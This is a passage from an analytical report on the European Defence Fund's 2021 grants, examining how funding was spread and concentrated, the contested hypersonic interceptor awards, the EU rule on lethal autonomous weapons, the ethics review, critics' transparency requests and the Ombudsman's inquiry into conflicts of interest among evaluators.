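### Wide cooperation or a few large firms

The main evidence of wide cooperation is the number of newcomers. In its evaluation, the Commission found that 504 of the 692 participants in the 2021 projects (73%) had never taken part in PADR, EDIDP or the Fund before. The share was bound to be high in the first year because the precursor programmes were small, but another 275 newcomers joined in 2022 and 286 in 2023. The Commission also heard of consortia that obtained national funding after failing to win an EU grant, so at least some of the partnerships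 had value without one.

The Commission found that in 15 member states, including Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Latvia, the Fund's 2021 grants were about as large as the country's own spending on defence research and development that year, or larger. This is good evidence that the money mattered outside the largest economies, though it also reflects how little some of these governments were spending.

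The projects include many countries partly because of the three-country rule and the bonus for small foreign partners. The Commission's expert group on the defence industry reported that consortia focused on SMEs, especially those in other countries, because this improved their chances and increased their bonus. Still, the average of eight countries is far above the minimum of three.

Five corporate groups received over 30% of the first call's funding, a high share for a programme with 692 participants. The two-thirds that went to France, Germany, Italy and Spain is less striking, because those countries also produce roughly 60% of the EU's economic output. Science|Business attributes the concentration among firms to the Fund's emphasis on late-stage development, which takes most of the budget and usually requires a big company, and to the long contractual histories that big companies often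 have with their defence ministries.

The counts show that membership was wide but the money was concentrated. They can't show whether a small firm with a €0.7 million share did work the project depended on or was included mainly for the bonus.

They also don't show whether the Commission gave up quality for geographical balance. Brehon suspects that it did, and quotes a regular participant: "The more players there are, the more difficult it is." The distribution of coordinators fits that suspicion, but it would look much the same if firms in smaller countries had written good proposals. Telling these explanations apart would require the evaluators' scores for the losing bids.

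## Reactions, criticism and checks on the awards

### The first responses

The Commission presented the awards as proof that the Fund's approach worked. In the press release that Valpolini reprinted, Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission executive vice-president, said the projects showed that European defence cooperation could succeed "on a wide scale". Thierry Breton said the Fund was already "delivering concrete results" and that cooperation benefited all member states.

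Vestager's claim fits the participation figures, although the "almost 700 companies" she mentioned included universities and public bodies. Breton's claim was premature because no consortium had signed a grant agreement yet. Malta also had no participant.

The defence press mostly repeated the Commission's figures, with some errors. In Defense News' *European Defence Fund unveils first round of awardees*, Vivienne Machi wrote that the "vast majority" of the projects related to air, ground and naval combat. By the article's own figures, those three fields received about €452 million, or 39% of the money. Centre Delàs counted only 13 projects in those fields, even when it included air and missile defence and military mobility and protection.

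Winning companies welcomed their grants. MBDA, a missile maker owned by Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo, received €25 million for MARSEUS, a project on missiles that can hit targets beyond the operator's line of sight. It called the award a "second step" after earlier work under EDIDP. MBDA had also competed in the same round for a grant four times as large, but lost.

### The dispute over the hypersonic interceptor

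That competition was for EU HYDEF, a concept study for an interceptor against hypersonic missiles. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. An MBDA vice-president quoted in InternetUA's *Європа створює ракету HYDIS для знищення гіперзвукової зброї* (2026) said that even a small manoeuvre can move the predicted interception point by tens or hundreds of kilometres.

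MBDA had already started work on Aquila, a three-stage interceptor, and hoped it would earn the company a place in the project. Atalayar confirms that the winning team, led by Sener of Spain with Diehl Defence of Germany in charge of the technical work, beat a coalition led by MBDA France. According to Meta-Defense, a French commentary site, much of the French defence world was furious because none of the winners had experience with hypersonic weapons or with intercepting ballistic missiles.

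Rafael Orbe of Sener gave three reasons for the victory: the technical proposal, the partners' commitment and "institutional support". Government backing was a legitimate strength, not in itself evidence of a political decision, because the evaluators of development proposals had to consider whether states were committed to the product. Without the scores for both bids, an outsider can't tell whether the experts undervalued MBDA's experience or Sener's proposal was better.

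In March 2023 MBDA's chief executive, Eric Beranger, said the company would continue with Aquila, according to Aviation Week's *MBDA Seeks Alternative Partners For Hypersonic Interceptor Project*. He acknowledged that bringing it to market would cost "billions" of euros. *MBDA Details Aquila European Hypersonic Interceptor Concept* reported that the Commission then gave HYDIS², a rival study led by MBDA, €80 million from its 2023 programme without a call for proposals.

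Defense News' *Europe's Hydis project settles on concept for hypersonic interceptor* (2026) attributes the second grant to objections from France and MBDA. The European Commission's *EDF 2023 project Hypersonic Defence Interceptor Study (HYDIS²) entrusted to OCCAR* (2023) cites as justification the threat from hypersonic weapons, including their reported use against Ukraine. Both explanations may be true, but the threat that led Europe to want an interceptor does not explain why it needed a second study of one.

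| | EU HYDEF | HYDIS² |
|---|---|---|
| Route to funding | Won the 2021 call | Direct award in the 2023 programme |
| Money from the Fund | €100 million | €80 million |
| Money from states | €10 million from Belgium, Germany, Norway, Poland and Spain | About €60 million from France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| Largest recipient of EU money | Diehl, €34.7 million | MBDA, more than €60 million across seven of its companies |

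The EU is therefore paying €180 million for two concept studies of the same kind of weapon, although the Fund's legal objectives include avoiding unnecessary duplication. The loser of an open competition received four-fifths of the winner's grant without having to compete again. The Fund's law allows some grants without a call, and there is a respectable case for funding both studies, because they cost little compared with a programme worth billions and give governments a choice of designs. But if the Commission had wanted two competing designs, it could have offered two grants in 2021.

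The two teams are now competing for the next phase. The 2026 call offers €100 million for an interceptor and can fund only one proposal. Defence Industry Europe's *Diehl Defence and SMS deepen HYDEF2 partnership to develop European interceptor* reports that Diehl has agreed to continue with SMS, a group of Spanish defence companies that took over coordination of HYDEF. Martin Chomsky reported for the same news site that MBDA France leads the other consortium, which aims to fly a full demonstrator by 2030. MBDA expected a decision in late November 2026, but no result appears to have been made public by early December.

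### The rule on autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of Regulation (EU) 2021/697 excludes two kinds of work from the Fund. The first is the development of anything that international law already prohibits. The second is the development of certain autonomous weapons. Anna Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a discussion paper for the arms-control organisation Article 36, quotes the second exclusion in full. Its phrases, in order, have these effects:

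| Wording of Article 10(6) | Effect |
|---|---|
| "actions for the development of lethal autonomous weapons" | Covers projects that develop such weapons |
| "without the possibility for meaningful human control" | Excludes a weapon only if people could not control it meaningfully |
| "over selection and engagement decisions" | Control must extend to choosing a target and to attacking it |
| "when carrying out strikes against humans" | Limits the exclusion to attacks on people |
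| "shall not be eligible for support from the Fund" | Bars EU money, but not national money |
| "without prejudice to the possibility of providing funding" | Introduces the exception |
| "for actions for the development of early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes" | Keeps defensive systems eligible |

The word "possibility" leaves room for dispute. If a drone can be set either to wait for an operator's approval or to attack by itself, its developers could argue that it is eligible because a person could control it, even if an army later leaves it in automatic mode. The limit to "strikes against humans" is also unclear, because a weapon that picks out tanks is targeting vehicles with people inside. The Regulation settles neither case, and the 24 terms defined in Article 2 do not include meaningful human control.

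The exception for defence exists because a system that protects a ship from incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Such a system would normally target missiles, so the exception matters most where a defensive weapon could also hit people.

The lawmakers narrowed the rule during negotiations. The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble and made their eligibility depend on developments in international law. The European Parliament then proposed a binding exclusion for weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text added the word "possibility", the reference to humans and the exception.

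Even so, Turek considers it the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek recommended that Fund officials explain at those talks how they apply the test. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell how strict the rule is.

### How the ethics review works

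The exclusion is one of the things the Commission has to check before it signs a grant agreement. A broader ethics review runs alongside it, under Article 7 of the Regulation by the European Parliament and Council:

1. The consortium answers general questions about its proposal, on subjects such as personal data, human participants, the environment and AI. If any of them apply, it writes an ethics self-assessment.
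2. The Commission and independent experts screen the proposal to find out whether it raises serious ethical issues.
3. If it does, the Commission and the experts carry out a more thorough ethics assessment.
4. The Commission rejects a proposal that is ethically unacceptable. For one that is acceptable but sensitive, it writes conditions into the grant agreement.
5. The participants obtain any approvals they need from ethics committees or data protection authorities before they start the work concerned.

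The European Commission asks applicants whose projects involve AI to specify which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important decisions.

For example, a consortium that wants to build software to find enemy vehicles in drone footage and suggest which to attack would have to list searching, identifying and ranking as automated functions. It would also have to consider what happens if the software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, and how an operator with 20 suggestions on a screen could examine each one properly. A good answer would give the time available for each decision and the information the operator sees, rather than just state that "a human remains in the loop". The experts reviewing the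 proposal would have to spot a weak answer while working largely from the applicant's own description.

### What the critics tested

Centre Delàs and ENAAT, the network it belongs to, have produced the most detailed criticism of the 2021 awards. Their first study was a 2023 working paper by Pere Brunet, Teresa de Fortuny and Xavier Bohigas. The International Peace Bureau's *New working paper* explains that they surveyed the 60 projects and described 14 in more detail, relying heavily on EU data.

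The researchers concluded that every project they analysed fitted poorly with the EU's founding values. Projects using deep learning worried them most, because such systems make errors, are hard to explain and lack proper oversight. These are real problems, and the Commission funded FaRADAI partly to study robustness. But the researchers' overall conclusion follows from their objection to EU spending on weapons. Someone who thinks Europe needs stronger armed forces could reach the opposite conclusion from the same project sheets.

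ENAAT's *EDF 2021 projects fit ill with EU’s founding principles and values* goes too far in stating that member states must buy the resulting products and that total spending will be five times the EU's contribution. The law requires evidence that at least two states *intend* to buy or use the product, and only from the prototype stage onwards. The full cost of the 2021 projects is about 13% more than the EU grants, so nearly all of the fivefold increase would have to come from later purchases that nobody has yet promised.

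The second study, published by Brunet at Centre Delàs in December 2024, tested how much the Commission would disclose about six projects, namely the patrol corvette, FAMOUS2, EPIIC, EICACS, EuroHAPS and the medical project COUNTERACT. Together they received €396.7 million, or 34% of the funding, though the report's summary also mistakenly gives this share as "nearly half". The sample is useful for tracing the funding but less representative than Brunet claims. It leaves out small-firm projects, projects mainly about AI, and EU HYDEF, which had the largest grant of the projects named here.

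ENAAT sought information in two ways. One was through the European Parliament, where Marc Botenga and Özlem Demirel asked about each of the six projects. Centre Delàs found the replies vague, with some justification, since the Commission did not provide the list of automated cockpit tasks that the members had requested for EPIIC. But some replies were specific, such as the one on COUNTERACT, which named the toxins and the stage of testing planned for each treatment.

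The other was ENAAT's request on 28 May 2024 for all documents on how the Commission had reviewed the legality and ethics of the 101 projects from the first two calls. The correspondence is public in ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. In June the Commission identified four documents, one of which, the guide for applicants, was already public. The Commission refused to release the other three (two guidance notes on the law of war and a description of its methods), saying that disclosure could seriously undermine its decision-making. ENAAT appealed the next day, and the Commission released all three on 1 August.

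The four documents were general guidance, and Centre Delàs found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references, with no minimum requirements for a proper assessment. That weakens the Commission's original reason for secrecy, since a list of treaties is hardly sensitive. But ENAAT had also asked for the reviews of individual projects and received none, so the critics have not seen a completed ethics assessment.

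### Is the ethics review a "box-ticking exercise"?

Centre Delàs calls the applicants' self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". Its best evidence is the Commission's answer when Demirel asked, in another question, whether any project had ever been judged ethically unacceptable and then modified, suspended or rejected. The Commission said it had not rejected any proposal that had received conditional ethics approval. It added that the funded projects complied with international law and that it could not publish the experts' names.

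The answer could fit either a strict or a careless review, so it gives neither side much support. A proposal with conditional approval has already passed the review, provided that it meets the conditions, so it would be surprising if many such proposals failed later. The answer also leaves out how many proposals failed outright, how many received conditions, and whether any consortium changed its plans because of them.

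There is some evidence against the charge. The AI questions require written explanations rather than ticked boxes. In at least one case, EPIIC, the review led to conditions in the grant agreement, but the Commission has not published them. They might limit what the virtual assistant may do or only require another report.

The evidence supports the narrower criticism that the review relies heavily on what applicants say about themselves and that the Commission discloses too little for outsiders to judge it. The lack of disclosure is a serious fault in itself, because Article 7 requires the procedures to be "as transparent as possible". The Commission could answer much of the criticism without revealing military secrets by publishing, for each call, how many proposals needed a full assessment, how many received conditions and what kinds.

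Centre Delàs also objects to the influence of arms companies. In 2015 the Commission set up a group of 16 members, six of whom represented arms companies, and the group's report led to the Commission's proposal for the Fund. Four of those companies, Airbus, Indra, Leonardo and Saab, were among the five largest recipients in the 2021 call. This overlap is a fair reason to be suspicious of how the Fund was designed, but it is weaker evidence about how the experts chose the winners, since large contractors would probably win a large share of any defence programme. MBDA was also represented in the group, and it lost the competition for the interceptor. The later direct award to MBDA is better evidence of influence than the result of the 2021 call.

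### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The EU normally publishes the names of its outside evaluators, but the Fund's law makes an exception, so the experts who judge the proposals are anonymous to the public. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, therefore opened an inquiry on 10 November 2023 into how the Commission prevents conflicts of interest among these experts, including those who carry out ethics reviews.

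Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 9 December 2024. Her *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* found that the Commission relied largely on what the experts declared. The Commission compared their CVs with the members of each consortium and sometimes looked at sources such as LinkedIn. It did not systematically ask about shares in defence companies or about relatives who worked for them, although it asks experts in some other fields for detailed declarations of interests.

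In the 2021 call, the Commission removed two evaluators from a topic after they declared a possible conflict, and reassigned two ethics experts. These low numbers are only mildly reassuring, because they would not include experts who failed to declare a conflict. The Commission had the right to audit its experts but had never done so.

O'Reilly's office also inspected nine internal notes on conflicts of interest that experts had declared. Only two contained a systematic assessment, but in all nine cases the Commission had taken the expert off at least the proposal concerned. These decisions were reasonable, although poorly documented. The inquiry did not find that a conflict had affected any award.

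O'Reilly suggested a full declaration of interests and a standard template for assessing conflicts. By July 2025 the Commission had agreed to ask experts about direct investments in defence companies and family members with links to the industry, to keep structured records, and to improve its software so that it searches for conflicts automatically, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund* (2025). These measures should make later calls more trustworthy, but they came three years too late for the selection of the 2021 projects.

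### Whether the Fund works

In June 2025 the European Commission published its interim evaluation, the broadest official check so far. The Commission wrote that the Fund "plays a crucial role" in supporting the EU's strategic autonomy, but acknowledged that it had little evidence of results because no project had finished. The law set no starting values or targets for the Fund's performance indicators, so there was no agreed standard for success. None of the grant recipients answered the Commission's question about patents from their projects.

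It therefore relied mainly on early signs: partnerships between companies, shared funding and governments' commitments to buy. These signs are relevant to a programme meant to make firms cooperate across borders, but they do not show that a new armoured vehicle will be better or cheaper than one a single country could have built.

The Commission was also evaluating its own programme and gathered views from about 330 organisations. Three of its six workshops were for the governments that vote on the Fund's annual programme and two were for grant recipients, though it also surveyed organisations that had received no grants. The evaluation is a good source on how the Fund operates, but a weaker one on whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

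### Too small, too slow or too cautious

Unlike the peace groups, some critics think the Fund does too little. In the first days after the awards, Nicholas Nelson of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Defense News that the grants should be "fewer in number, but greater in size". He wanted larger investments in start-ups and small firms instead of support for national champions.

The complaint that the money was scattered is only partly right, since 11 of the 60 projects received more than €30 million each and the many small grants took up little of the budget. Nelson's point about young companies is stronger, because a grant of at most €4 million, shared among several partners, will rarely pay for a small firm to turn a promising technology into a product. His preference for start-ups is the opposite of what Centre Delàs wants, but both object to how much money goes to the largest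 contractors.

The Fund is slow. EU HYDEF won its grant in July 2022, but SMS did not sign the contract until the end of October 2023, as Janes (2023) reported. Even the direct award to MBDA did not become a contract until May 2024. The Commission normally allows a year and a half from publishing a call to signing the grants, or up to a year more when another body manages the project. That may be tolerable for a warship, but drone designs can be out of date by the time the grants are signed.

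The charge of excessive caution is harder to test. The law reserves between 4% and 8% of the Fund for disruptive technologies, and the 2021 call allocated just over 5% to them. The open and small-firm calls accounted for roughly another 8%. Most of the remaining money went to subjects that government representatives had agreed in advance. Agreeing on subjects in advance makes armies more likely to want the results, but leaves less room for inventions that no ministry has thought to request.

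Demand has grown much faster than the budget. The Commission received 612 proposals for the 2026 calls, which offer about €1 billion in grants, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). That was 49% more proposals than the year before. If the Commission again selects about 60, nine out of ten will be rejected. Awarding fewer, larger grants, as Nelson proposed, would raise the rejection rate further unless the budget also grew.
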